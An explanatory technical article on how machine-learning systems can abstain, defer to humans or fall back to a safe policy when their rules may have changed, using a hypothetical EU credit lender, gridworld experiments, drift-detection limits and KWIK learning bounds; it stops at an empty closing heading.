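# Abstention, deferral and safe fallback when a learner suspects its rules have changed

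## What does it mean for a learner's rules to change, and what are its cautious options?

A machine-learning system, or learner, learns its behaviour from data, either past cases labelled with the correct answer or the results of trial and error in an environment that gives rewards. People then use it, often for years, on the assumption that what held in the data still holds. Sometimes the correct answers change, actions start to have different consequences, or the rewards change. A learner with no way to react keeps producing the same answers with the same confidence scores as before.

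A learner that has some evidence of such a change, but no certainty, can decline to answer (abstention), pass the case to a person or another system (deferral), or hand control to a simpler policy that its designers believe is safe (a fallback policy). Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace the idea of holding back to two 1970 papers, by Chow and by Hellman, on classifiers that may refuse to classify. Later work is spread over several fields that use different words for the same things, so the definitions need some care.

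### One lender and two kinds of change

A hypothetical lender in the European Union uses a classifier, a learner that sorts cases into categories, to decide whether to grant consumer credit. The law in this example is real. The lender's staff trained the classifier on ten years of files. Each file contains the applicant's income, expenses and debts, the amount requested, and the decision (grant or refuse) that the lender's lawyers consider correct.

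Article 18 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) allows a creditor to provide credit only if its assessment indicates that the consumer will probably meet the agreement's obligations. Fellner Wratzfeld & Partners' *The New Consumer Credit Law Amendment Act 2026 (VerKRÄG 2026)* (2026), a law firm's guide to the Austrian version, lists this condition among the changes from the 2008 regime. The directive applies from 20 November 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Consumer credits* (2023), the official summary of the act. An applicant might have a steady job but face repayments that would take nearly everything she has left after rent. The lender used to accept such people at a higher interest rate. Her file gets "grant" in October and "refuse" in December, though nothing in it has changed. This is a rule change, meaning a change in what follows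 from a situation or an action.

Suppose instead that the law stays the same and the lender signs a contract with an online shop. The lender now receives many applications for €150 from nineteen-year-olds. The classifier has seen few of these and may do badly on them, but the standard for granting credit has not changed, and everything the classifier learned from earlier applications remains true. This is an input shift, meaning that the mix of situations changes while the rules stay the same.

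If X is the features of a case and y is its correct answer, the probability of meeting a given case with a given answer is P(X, y) = P(X) × P(y | X). An input shift changes P(X), the mix of cases, while a rule change alters P(y | X), the answer that goes with a case. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses "concept drift" for a change in either factor or both, and calls the input shift "virtual" drift (statisticians call it "covariate shift") and the rule change "actual" drift. An input shift doesn't move the true boundary between the categories, but a learner that drew its own boundary from too few examples can still make mistakes on the shifted inputs.

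Real events tend to combine both kinds of change. According to Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026), the 2008 rules generally covered credit between €200 and €75,000, and the new directive drops the lower limit. A lender that used to approve small loans without its classifier may start sending them to it on the same day that the standard for granting credit changes.

Whether an event counts as a change of rule or a change of inputs also depends on how the designers framed the task. If the lender had trained its classifier to predict whether an applicant will repay, the new law would leave P(y | X) roughly unchanged, because the law does not affect applicants' ability to repay. Only the use of the prediction would change. The choice of features matters too. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) illustrates mixed drift with card fraud, and classes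 the holiday change in shoppers' habits as a change of rule and the fraudsters' new tactics as a change of inputs. One could well argue the reverse, since holidays alter which purchases occur, whereas a fraudster who learns to imitate ordinary purchases alters the probability that an ordinary-looking purchase is fraudulent. The distinction is sound, but people will not always agree on how to apply it to real data.

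### Labels, dynamics and rewards

For the lender, the correct label changed. For learners that act in sequence, such as a robot or a game-playing program, two other things can change. The standard way to describe such learners is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. "Markov" means that the odds of what comes next depend only on the present state and action. The probability of next state s′ and reward r after action a in state s is written p(s′, r | s, a). A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the agent tries to find one that collects as much reward as possible over time, usually with later rewards counting for less.

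The rules can change in what an action leads to (changed dynamics) or in what the result is worth (changed rewards). Changed labels could formally count as changed rewards if we treat each classification as a one-step task that rewards the right answer. The separate name is useful because a deployed classifier often gets no reward signal.

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, divide the agent's interaction with its environment into five components, any of which can change. They implement all five changes in a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles and one target. The agent can move up, down, left or right, or stay put, and it sees only a square patch around itself. Conditions stay constant until episode 250, when the experimenters introduce a change while the agent continues to learn.

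| Component | Change in the gridworld | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | The agent starts on the right side instead of the bottom | Input shift |
| Transition dynamics | Obstacles that stood still move one cell per step | Rule change: dynamics |
| Reward mechanism | Rewards for a move, a collision and the target go from −0.0001, −10 and +10 to −0.1, −1 and +1 | Rule change: rewards |
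| Observation mechanism | The agent's view arrives displaced by one cell along both axes | Borderline |
| Policy implementation | The program rounds the agent's action scores to fixed steps | A change in the learner itself |

The change in the reward row can alter the best route even when the map and the moves stay the same. Suppose a shortcut risks one collision and the safe detour takes 20 extra moves. Under the old values, the detour adds a penalty of 0.002 and a collision adds 10, so the detour is better whenever the risk of collision exceeds 0.02 per cent. Under the new values, the detour adds 2 and a collision adds 1, so the shortcut is better even if the collision is certain.

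The displaced view is a borderline case because the world's rules stay the same, but the same picture now calls for a different move. To the agent, this looks much like a changed label. Wibowo and colleagues treat it as a separate source of change, which is reasonable since they are testing which disturbances a method withstands.

A shift of this kind is a change in the mechanism that generates events, not just in what the agent observes. If the obstacles had always moved one cell per step under a fixed rule, the agent would see something new at every step, but no shift would occur, as Wibowo and colleagues point out. Replacing that rule with random or two-cell moves would be a shift. Some changes of mechanism also leave no trace in what the agent observes.

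The rules may change between training and deployment, during operation, or both. A learner already operating when they change can compare its observations from before and after, but one deployed afterward has only its training data for comparison.

### Declining, handing over and falling back

Hendrickx and colleagues describe an abstaining model as two parts, a predictor h and a rejector r. If the rejector accepts a case x, the model outputs h(x); otherwise it outputs a symbol that means "no answer". Ideally, the rejector would reject any case where h differs from the true relation h* by more than a given tolerance. Nobody knows h*, so in practice the rejector relies on indirect evidence that h may be wrong. It can filter cases before they reach the predictor by comparing each one with the training set, or it can use the predictor's output, typically a confidence score. Designers can also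 merge both parts into one model that can output "reject".

They distinguish two grounds for rejecting. Ambiguity means the model cannot recover the right answer in some region, for instance because near-identical past cases had different outcomes. Novelty means the case resembles nothing in the training data. The applicant with the steady job fits neither description. The lender has seen thousands like her and accepted nearly all of them, so the classifier scores her as a confident "grant". An ideal rejector would abstain on her case because its standard h* would have changed with the law, but a rejector built from the old files has no information about that change.

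Deferral passes the decision to someone else. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) presents learning to defer as a generalisation of learning to reject. Instead of incurring a fixed penalty for rejecting a case, the system can send it to a human expert. The value of deferral then depends on how good the expert is on that case, so deferring to a loan officer who has not read the new directive does not help. Article 18 also gives consumers a right to request human review when a lender uses automated processing, in which case the applicant, rather than the learner, triggers the deferral.

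A fallback policy suits tasks that require a decision at every moment, where doing nothing counts as an action. The lender's fallback could be a short checklist that approves only small loans to applicants with ample verified income. In the gridworld, it could be the action "stay". Designers believe such a policy is safe based on what they know about the rules, but that belief can also become outdated. For example, staying still may no longer be safe once the obstacles start to move.

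### Trigger, response and resumption

Each of these policies needs a trigger (the test that decides when the learner holds back), a response (what happens instead), and a rule for resuming normal work. Published methods tend to specify the trigger in detail but hardly specify the resumption rule.

The Drift Detection Method, which Lu and colleagues describe as one of the most cited detectors, tracks the learner's error rate as correct answers come in. When the rise in errors reaches a warning level, the method starts to build a new learner while the old one goes on predicting. When the rise reaches a higher drift level, the new learner takes over at once. Between the two levels, the method places no limits on the old learner's predictions, though there is already reason to distrust them. A cautious version would defer cases during that interval.

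Deciding when to resume using the classifier is hard because the lender's choice of cautious option affects what evidence it collects. If staff decide the deferred applications, their decisions show what the classifier should have answered, and the lender can compare them with what the classifier would have answered. If the classifier abstains and nobody decides, the lender gets no such record and has no new grounds for switching the classifier back on. If a fallback policy acts instead, the lender sees only the results of that policy's actions.

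It also matters whether the old rules might return. Khan and Sadaoui describe recurrent drift, in which an earlier pattern comes back after an interval, as seasonal spending does. A learner that paused can then resume where it stopped, while one that overwrote its knowledge has to relearn it.

### Ten loans

*Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) gives the standard definitions of the two basic measures. Coverage is the share of cases that the learner handles itself, P[s(X) = 1], where s is 1 for an accepted case and 0 for a withheld one. Selective risk is the average loss on the accepted cases, E[ℓ(f(X), Y) | s(X) = 1], where f is the predictor and ℓ the loss. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, selective risk is the error rate on the accepted cases.

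Here are ten applications that reach the lender after the law has changed.

| Application | Classifier's answer | Correct answer now | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | grant | grant | silent |
| 2 | refuse | refuse | silent |
| 3 | grant | refuse | fires |
| 4 | grant | grant | silent |
| 5 | refuse | refuse | silent |
| 6 | grant | refuse | fires |
| 7 | grant | grant | fires |
| 8 | grant | refuse | silent |
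| 9 | refuse | refuse | silent |
| 10 | grant | refuse | fires |

The trigger does not fire on six of the ten applications, so coverage is 60 per cent. The classifier gets one of those six wrong, number 8, so selective risk is 1/6, or about 17 per cent. Without the trigger, it would have got four of the ten wrong.

Application 7 is a false alarm, because the trigger fires although the classifier would have done well. Application 8 is a single case of the opposite failure, in which the classifier errs and the trigger does not fire. A missed change is a rule change after which the trigger does not fire while the learner errs. The lender would have had one if the trigger had also failed to fire on applications 3, 6 and 10.

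A low selective risk is easy to get by withholding many decisions. If the trigger fired on every "grant", the classifier would handle only applications 2, 5 and 9 and would never grant a loan. Its selective risk would be zero, with coverage of 30 per cent and three false alarms. Selective risk therefore has to be read alongside coverage, and even together they don't measure what happens to the withheld cases.

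Regret takes withheld cases into account by measuring the gap between what the learner achieved and what a stated comparison policy would have achieved. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1, a wrong one −1 and a withheld case 0, and the comparison policy knows the new law and scores 10 on ten cases. A learner that gets five right, gets one wrong and abstains on four scores 5 − 1 = 4, a regret of 6. If it instead defers those four to a reviewer who gets them all right, with 0.25 deducted for each deferral, it scores 7, a regret of 3. The same decisions would have a different regret against a different comparison policy, so a regret figure means little unless the reader knows which policy was used.

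### What caution has to beat

One of the lender's blunter options is to carry on as before. On the ten applications this scores 6 − 4 = 2, a regret of 8, which is worse than abstaining. But the ranking depends on the penalty for an error. If a wrong decision scored 0, the same as no decision, carrying on would score 6 and abstaining 5, because abstaining would give up a correct decision on application 7. Carrying on is also best whenever the suspicion is mistaken.

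The standard advice in the drift literature is to retrain at once. In the general procedure that Khan and Sadaoui set out, the classifier retrains on a window of recent cases, with their correct answers, as soon as the drift measure passes a threshold. This requires correct answers, but few are available just after a change, and the window may still contain cases from before it. The lender has ten examples of the new rule, four of which contradict thousands of older files, and ten are hardly enough to locate the new boundary. Khan and Sadaoui add that a new pattern must stay stable for some time before anyone can tell it from noise. If the alarm was false, retraining replaces a well-founded model with one based on a handful of cases. The learner can also combine the two options, holding back while it collects the data for retraining.

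The lender can also switch the classifier off for good. That scores 0 on the ten applications, and its regret of 10 grows with every further application that a working system could have decided correctly. But if a wrong decision scores −5 instead of −1, stopping is no longer the worst choice, because carrying on scores −14 and abstaining on four cases scores 5 − 5 = 0, the same as stopping. If a wrong decision scores below −5, the lender does better to stop than to rely on this trigger.

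## Can a learner tell from what it observes that the rules have changed?

Among the lender's ten applications, the trigger fired on numbers 3, 6, 7 and 10, and three of those four alarms were right. Suppose the trigger used only the applicants' files. If the same four people had applied with the same files in October, before the new law, it would still have fired on all four, and every alarm would have been false, so its good record in December would be a coincidence. To react to the change itself, a trigger needs an observation that would be different under the new rule, and the learner may not have one.

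### Why inputs alone cannot reveal a changed label

Suppose a classifier f is fixed after training, and a trigger receives the next n inputs, X₁ to Xₙ, without their correct answers. The trigger computes a statistic T from these inputs, such as the average income, the distance from the training files, or the classifier's average confidence. Confidence depends only on the inputs because f is fixed, so the same file always gets the same score.

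1. The rule change alters P(y | X) but leaves the distribution of the whole sequence X₁, …, Xₙ as it was.
2. T takes a value in some range exactly when the inputs belong to the set of sequences that produce such a value. That set has the same probability before and after the change, so T has the same distribution before and after.
3. The trigger fires when T enters its alarm range, so the probability of an alarm is also the same before and after.

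A trigger that gave a false alarm in 5 per cent of weeks under the old rules will also fire in 5 per cent of weeks under the new ones. A more sensitive threshold raises both rates together.

*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026) extends this to cases where the input distribution changes slightly. It uses balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of changed periods that the trigger flags and the share of unchanged periods that it leaves alone. Tossing a coin scores 50 per cent. Let δ be the total variation distance between the old and new input distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. A trigger that uses only inputs can have a balanced accuracy of at most ½(1 + δ), which is 50 per cent when δ = 0 and 55 per cent when δ = 0.1.

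The bound also covers monitors that add up evidence over many days, in which case δ measures the change in the whole path of inputs. It covers disagreement between two fixed models too, because both use the same inputs. Sanderink, who studies models that rank stocks, credits the basic limit to earlier work on drift.

The proof applies only if the joint distribution of the inputs stays the same and the classifier stays fixed. The first condition is stricter than requiring each input to look normal on its own. If the lender's mix of applicants stayed constant but similar applicants began to arrive in clusters, a trigger could detect the change. The second condition fails once the classifier's owners retrain it on fresh labels, because its scores then carry information from those labels.

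Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, tested triggers of this kind on 1.37 million loans from the Lending Club credit dataset, which covers 2008 to 2018. A simple model trained on the 2008 loans predicted defaults. Four monitors compared each of the ten later years with 2008, using the input features, the model's scores, the uncertainty of its predictions and its confidence. Solozobov flipped the recorded outcome for a growing share of loans, from 3 per cent in 2009 to 25 per cent from 2013 onward, without changing the features. In all ten years, all four monitors gave the same readings with the flips as without them.

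The monitors never read the labels, so the result could not have been different, and Solozobov presents it as a check that no label information had leaked into them. It illustrates the proof but adds no independent support. The run without any artificial change is more informative. In that run, all four monitors had passed their alarm thresholds by 2012 and stayed above them, because borrowers and lending standards had changed since 2008. An operator would have seen the same "critical" alert whether or not a quarter of the labels had flipped.

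In Sanderink's test with photographs, an average of predicted errors over 10,000 images detected corrupted images but not changed labels. AUROC is the probability that this average ranks a randomly chosen changed batch above an unchanged one. It was 0.955 when the images were corrupted and exactly 0.500, which is chance, when the images stayed the same and only their labels changed.

### What each kind of rule change leaves behind

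Changes in dynamics, the probabilities of the next state p(s′ | s, a), are the easiest of the three to notice because an agent ordinarily observes the consequences of its actions. If the new rule produces something that was impossible before, such as movement of a fixed obstacle, one clear observation is enough. Otherwise the agent needs several. For example, if a robot's grip used to succeed in 95 per cent of attempts and now succeeds in 80 per cent, an ideal test given both rates would need about 21 attempts, on average, before the evidence favoured the new rate by 20 to 1.

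An agent can use this evidence only if it has something to compare it with. A policy alone maps states to actions and doesn't predict what comes next, so the designers have to add a model of transitions or keep logs from training. The agent also collects evidence only about the actions it takes. If the floor in one room has become slippery and the robot never goes there, its records will be no different.

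An agent can tell that its rewards have changed only if it still receives them after deployment. Many agents don't, because the program or the people who scored them in training are no longer involved. With a fixed policy π, the probability of a sequence of states and actions is p(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁), and so on. This product doesn't include rewards, so if they change and the agent does not observe them, the distribution of its observations stays the same. The agent is then in the same position as the classifier without labels.

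The agent in Wibowo and colleagues' gridworld still receives rewards after the change. The penalty for its first move is a thousand times larger than before, so it can tell after one step that something is different. The penalty for a collision is also smaller, but the agent observes this only if it collides. An agent that has learned to stay well clear of obstacles might never discover that the risky shortcut is now the better route.

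A learner can detect that labels have changed only where it receives labels, and they often arrive late. Solozobov gives typical delays of 30 to 180 days in fraud detection and 12 to 36 months in consumer credit, where the lender must wait to see whether the borrower repays.

Once labels arrive, supervised drift detection can use them. The standard example is the Drift Detection Method, and *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) gives its formula. After i labelled cases with error rate p, the method computes the standard deviation s = √(p(1 − p)/i) and stores p_min and s_min, the values of p and s when their sum was lowest. It issues a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min and declares a drift at p_min + 3s_min. If the lender's classifier has made 2 per cent errors over 1,000 labelled decisions, s is about 0.0044, so the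 drift level is about 3.3 per cent. If the new law then raises the error rate on new cases to 12 per cent, p + s reaches the drift level after roughly 90 more labelled decisions.

A classifier's error rate is an imperfect sign that the rules have changed. It can rise under the old rule because the inputs have become harder, and it can stay flat after a change if some of the classifier's old mistakes become correct while new ones appear. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, call the link between a model's loss and a real change of rule "rather vague" and dependent on the type of model.

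Partial outcomes can help a learner detect a change sooner. Sanderink's stock model predicted how shares would rank over the next 20 trading days, and one monitor compared those predictions with returns from part of that period. It reached an AUROC of 0.796 and raised the alarm a median of 25 trading days before a slower monitor that waited for complete outcomes. These figures come from a historical simulation on at most 100 US stocks. An early outcome is useful only if it depends on the rule that may have changed. A missed first instalment is an early sign of default, but the lender could not infer from it that the legal standard for granting credit had changed.

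### When a changed label also moves the inputs

Labels are expensive as well as slow. Sethi and Kantardzic estimate that having crowd workers label 0.5 per cent of the 500 million daily posts on Twitter would cost $50,000 a day and keep 350 people busy. Such costs are the main reason for unsupervised drift detection, which monitors the inputs without using labels. Defenders of this approach can accept the proof above but argue that its premise is rarely true in practice, because whatever changes the labels usually changes the inputs too.

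Sethi and Kantardzic's method uses this idea. It counts how many new cases fall in the margin, the region near a classifier's decision boundary where the classifier is unsure, and treats a marked change in that count as a reason to suspect that the rules have changed. On six datasets with artificial drift and four from cybersecurity, the method performed about as well as a detector given every label, and it gave far fewer false alarms than methods that react to any change in the features. So the reply has some experimental support, at least for changes that move cases into or out of the margin. That support doesn't extend to cases like the applicant with the steady job, who stays far on the "grant" side.

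Practitioners have been cautious about assuming that input shifts and label changes happen together. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), who work at American Express, state in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* that without labels they can detect only an input shift, either alone or combined with a label change. Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Time to Retrain?*, a study carried out partly at the telecoms company Ericsson, observe that many published methods assume the two changes happen together, although nothing guarantees that they do.

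In *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) use the causal relations between the label and the inputs to tell when the assumption is reasonable. If the label causes none of the inputs, the rule that produces it can change while the inputs keep their distribution, but if it causes some of them, a change in the rule may also affect those inputs.

The lender is in the first situation, because the contents of the file determine the correct decision and not the reverse. A classifier that diagnoses influenza from age and temperature is in the second, because influenza causes fever. If a vaccination campaign makes influenza rarer among old people, the right diagnosis for a given age changes. Fewer old patients also arrive with a fever, which a monitor on the inputs could detect.

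A hidden common cause can also link a change in the inputs to a change in the outcomes for given inputs. In an example from Barboza and colleagues, severely ill patients are more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover. If the hospital begins to admit sicker patients, more of them get the treatment, which is visible in the inputs. The recovery rate among treated patients also changes, although the treatment works as before.

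The coincidence may also be in timing, as when the new directive brings small loans to the lender's classifier on the day the standard for granting credit changes. A monitor on loan sizes would correctly signal a change that day, but it would draw attention to the €150 loans and away from the applicant with the steady job, whose file looks the same as always. The alarm helps only if the lender's staff also check familiar cases in response.

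A trigger that monitors a single score can miss even a large change in the inputs. In *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) trained a classifier on handwritten digits, monitored its confidence, and then replaced the digits with handwritten letters chosen so that their confidence scores matched those of the digits. The monitor did not detect the change, although none of the ten digits is a correct label for a letter.

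Some changes that a monitor misses are harmless. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) describes a case where the inputs and outcomes both shift very far but the relation between them doesn't change, so the monitor raises no alarm and the predictions remain valid. Solozobov cites the paper as a formal account of hidden label changes, but it describes the reverse case, in which the inputs shift undetected while the rule stays the same.

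### The coffee robot and the vase

A learner cannot work out the right response just from correctly detecting that an input is unfamiliar. *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut's research agenda from the University of California, Berkeley, describes a robot that learned to make coffee on worktops that held only mugs and ingredients. After deployment, it finds a vase on the worktop. Nothing in its training shows whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral.

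Suppose three reward functions agree on every situation without a vase, but one adds a point for breaking a vase, another deducts a point, and the third ignores vases. If the learner has trained only on empty worktops, all three predict its training data equally well, and more practice on empty worktops wouldn't help it choose between them.

The robot's problem is an input shift, since the owner's wishes about vases may never have changed. The robot has good evidence that the situation is new but none about what to do. The lender has the opposite problem, because its classifier sees a familiar file and confidently gives an out-of-date answer. A novelty detector could stop the robot but would not stop the classifier.

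Plaut accepts that adding vases to the training data would fix this example, but he doubts that anyone can cover every situation in advance, particularly as new ones keep arising. A better objection to his example is that the ambiguity depends on what else the robot has learned. A robot also trained on a large body of human writing would have good grounds to expect that people dislike having their vases broken. That would resolve the ambiguity in most kitchens, but not in one where the owner has put out a cracked vase for disposal. Plaut proposes that the agent ask for help and act cautiously until help arrives. This relies on the agent noticing that it should ask, which his group has tested on game-playing agents that cannot tell which of two goals their training rewarded.

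### Checking a random share of decisions

If a label change shows up in the labels, the lender can pay to have some decisions labelled. Suppose a lawyer who knows the current law checks a random share q of all decisions. Each wrong decision then has probability q of being checked. The chance that the first error caught is the k-th one made is q(1 − q)ᵏ⁻¹, so the average number of errors up to and including the first one caught is 1/q. With q = 1 per cent, that is about 100 errors.

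The rarity of the affected cases changes the delay but not this average. If the new law affects 10 per cent of applications and the classifier gets all of those wrong, 100 errors take about 1,000 decisions, of which the lawyer checks about ten. If it affects one application in a thousand, 100 errors take about 100,000 decisions, of which the lawyer checks about 1,000.

The actual number varies widely around the average. With q = 1 per cent, the lawyer catches at least one of the first 69 errors half the time, but misses all of the first 298 about one time in twenty. Raising q to 5 per cent lowers the average to 20 errors but requires five times as many checks.

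The calculation also assumes that one caught error is enough to reveal the change, which is true only if the classifier made no errors before. Suppose it was already wrong in 2 per cent of cases and the new law raises this to 12 per cent. An ideal test, given both rates, would need about 25 checks to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of a change. At one check per hundred decisions, that means 2,500 decisions and about 250 errors due to the new law. If the law affects only one case in a thousand, the error rate rises from 2 to 2.1 per cent, and the same test needs roughly 120,000 checks, by which time the law has caused some 12,000 errors. So when the classifier already makes errors, a rarer change causes many more of them before it is detected. The lender can avoid most of this delay by asking the lawyer to write down why each decision was wrong, because a single note such as "refuse, repayments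 too high under Article 18" is more informative than a small rise in the error rate.

The selection must be random, or at least give every kind of case some chance of being checked. If the lender checks only the classifier's low-confidence cases, it never checks the applicant with the steady job. KWIK ("knows what it knows") learners have a related weakness. They receive the correct answer only when they output "I don't know", so they stop receiving labels on cases they now answer confidently. The lawyer must also be able to judge the case now. Checking whether a loan meets the legal standard takes about an hour, but nobody can check today whether the borrower will repay in 2029.

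Pham and colleagues' system, CDSeer, comes close to this kind of audit. It clusters recent cases by similarity and has experts label a sample from the clusters, at most 1 per cent of the data. It then spreads those labels to neighbouring cases and trains a second model, the inspector, on the result. A supervised detector signals a change when the inspector's predictions differ too often from the deployed model's. On a private Ericsson dataset, CDSeer improved precision by 57.1 per cent over the best earlier method of its type, with 99 per cent fewer labels.

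Sampling from clusters covers the familiar cases as well as the odd ones, which is what the lender needs. But the step that spreads labels assumes that similar cases have the same correct answer. If the new law requires different decisions for two applicants whose files differ only in rent, the system may wrongly copy one applicant's label to the other.

An unsupervised monitor can make random checks more efficient by signalling when to do more of them. The lender might check 1 per cent of decisions in normal times and 10 per cent for a month after any alarm about its inputs. For changes that disturb the inputs, this would reduce the average number of errors made before a check finds one from 100 to ten. For other changes, the lender would still rely on the 1 per cent checks, and the average would remain 100.

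## Can a learner answer only when it is certain?

Random checks find some of a learner's errors after it has made them. A stricter approach is to let the learner answer only when its data determine the answer. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008; journal version 2011) formalized this idea as KWIK learning. A KWIK learner may output "I don't know" only a bounded number of times, and all its other answers must be accurate.

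Answering only when certain is most attractive where errors would do serious harm. In the AI alignment wiki page *Reliable prediction*, jessicat (2016) argues that most learning theory gives bounds too weak for settings where new data may not resemble the training data and a single wrong prediction could be catastrophic.

### The protocol

Before a run starts, the learner and its environment both have a class H of candidate rules, an accuracy parameter ε and a confidence parameter δ. An answer counts as accurate if its error is at most ε, and the run's probability of failure must be at most δ. The environment picks one rule h* from H without revealing it. Each round then has four steps.

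1. The environment picks an input x and shows it to the learner.
2. The learner outputs a prediction or "I don't know".
3. A prediction must be within ε of the correct answer h*(x). A single prediction outside that range makes the whole run a failure.
4. After "I don't know", the learner observes the correct answer or a noisy version of it. After a prediction it observes nothing.

Over the whole run, the number of "I don't know" outputs must stay below a bound B(ε, δ), which ideally grows no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that define H.

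The guarantee holds under any input shift, because it allows the environment to choose the least helpful inputs possible. If the online shop sends the lender thousands of nineteen-year-olds, a KWIK learner will either classify them correctly or abstain. The older framework of "probably approximately correct" learning is weaker here because it assumes that later inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. But KWIK learning still assumes that h* belongs to H and stays the same throughout the run.

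### Three ways to be certain

The simplest KWIK algorithm is memorisation, which works when the number of possible inputs is finite and the labels have no noise. The learner outputs "I don't know" the first time it sees an input, records the answer, and repeats it whenever that input appears again. It abstains at most |X| times, where |X| is the number of possible inputs.

Enumeration uses the class H instead. The learner keeps a list, called the version space, of the rules in H that no observation has contradicted. If all the remaining rules agree on a new input, the learner gives their answer. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know", observes the label and deletes every rule that got it wrong. Each abstention deletes at least one rule and the true rule always stays, so the learner abstains at most |H| − 1 times.

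Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with a bar that has n regular patrons. One of them, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The learner sees who is present and has to predict whether a fight will break out. With ten patrons there are 1,024 possible groups, so memorisation may need 1,024 abstentions. There are only 90 ways to choose an instigator and a peacemaker, so enumeration needs at most 89.

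When labels are noisy, one observation can't rule anything out. Suppose the learner must estimate the probability that a biased coin lands heads. It outputs "I don't know" for the first T tosses, records the results, and from then on reports the share of heads. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to be from its expected value, shows that T = (1/(2ε²)) ln(2/δ) tosses are enough for the estimate to be within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε and δ both set to 0.05, that is 738 tosses. Halving ε quadruples the number, while cutting δ to a tenth raises it only to 1,199.

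### Why an exploring agent seeks out what it does not know

Li and colleagues designed the framework mainly for reinforcement learning, where an agent's own actions determine which situations it meets next. An agent in an environment with 100 states and four actions has 40,000 transition probabilities to learn, one for each combination of state, action and next state, and it can treat each as a separate coin. To keep the total risk of failure at δ, it divides δ by 40,000. This raises the number of observations needed per coin only from 738 to about 2,860, because that number grows with the logarithm of 1/δ.

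An earlier algorithm, Rmax, marked each transition as known or unknown and encouraged the agent to visit the unknown ones. Li and colleagues show why this helps, using the example of an agent that repeatedly travels from a start to a goal along one of three paths. The agent doesn't know the formula for the cost of each stretch. It tries the middle path, which costs 13, and fits a formula to its observations. This formula predicts that the top path costs 14, so the agent keeps taking the middle path and never finds out that the top one costs 12.

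A KWIK learner tracks which costs it can infer from its observations and which are still unknown. Some stretches of the top path have unknown costs, so the learner provisionally sets them to zero, tries the path, and finds that it has a lower cost.

In this use, "I don't know" leads the agent to take more risks rather than hold back. This makes sense only if the agent can recover from whatever it finds.

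### What certainty costs

For some classes of rules, a learner that never guesses (a KWIK learner) may have to abstain very often. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) gives an example, restated here for lending. Suppose each file has n yes/no features and the lender must refuse exactly one of the 2ⁿ combinations. A learner that answers "grant" until it is wrong makes one mistake and then knows the rule. A KWIK learner can't rule out that the next new combination is the forbidden one, so it may abstain 2ⁿ − 1 times. With 20 features, that is up to 1,048,575 abstentions to avoid one mistake.

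Suppose a lender must refuse any loan whose repayments exceed a fixed share of income, and the learner has to find that share among 10,000 candidates, spaced 0.01 percentage points apart. If the learner could choose which applications to ask about, it could halve the range each time and finish in 14 questions. But it has to take applications as they come, and in an unhelpful order each abstention rules out only one candidate. Sayedi and colleagues therefore allow the learner up to k mistakes.

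With one mistake allowed, the learner counts how many of the remaining candidates give "grant" and how many give "refuse". If the smaller group has fewer than 100 members (the square root of 10,000), it answers with the larger group. Otherwise it abstains, and the label then removes at least 100 candidates, so this can happen at most 100 times. If the learner answers and is wrong, only the smaller group remains, and the learner can then use enumeration with fewer than 100 further abstentions. It abstains at most 200 times in total, compared with 9,999 for a learner that must never err.

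The general bound is (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)) abstentions. Sayedi and colleagues relate the problem to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. Someone with a single egg has to try every floor in turn, but a second egg lets them skip floors and cuts the number of drops in a 100-storey building to about 14.

Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, found the best possible deterministic algorithm for any class. For each possible output, it computes how many mistakes and abstentions the environment could still force, and it picks the output with the lowest figure. They also show that, for threshold rules like the lender's, the worst-case total is exactly the largest t for which the binomial coefficients C(t, 0) + C(t, 1) + … + C(t, k + 1) sum to at most |H|. For 10,000 candidates, the two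 results give these figures:

| Mistakes allowed | General limit on abstentions | Best possible total of mistakes and abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| 1 | 200 | 140 |
| 2 | 64 | 39 |
| 3 | 40 | 22 |

A learner that is allowed 13 mistakes never needs to abstain, because it can follow the majority of the remaining candidates, and each mistake eliminates at least half of them. Most lenders would accept one wrong decision to save thousands of hours of legal review. But allowing mistakes doesn't help in the settings jessicat describes, where the first mistake may be catastrophic.

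The general algorithm is slow because it consults every remaining rule, but Sayedi and colleagues found fast versions for some classes. Suppose the rule is to refuse any file that has at least one of certain warning signs, and the learner has to discover which of 20 possible signs count. If a file has no sign already known to count and only one unsettled sign, the learner abstains, and the label settles that sign. If it has two or more unsettled signs, the learner answers "refuse", and if that is wrong, none of those signs counts. Each mistake therefore settles at least two signs and each abstention settles one, so the learner makes at most ten mistakes, compared with the standard limit of 20 for a learner that never abstains.

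### When no candidate is right

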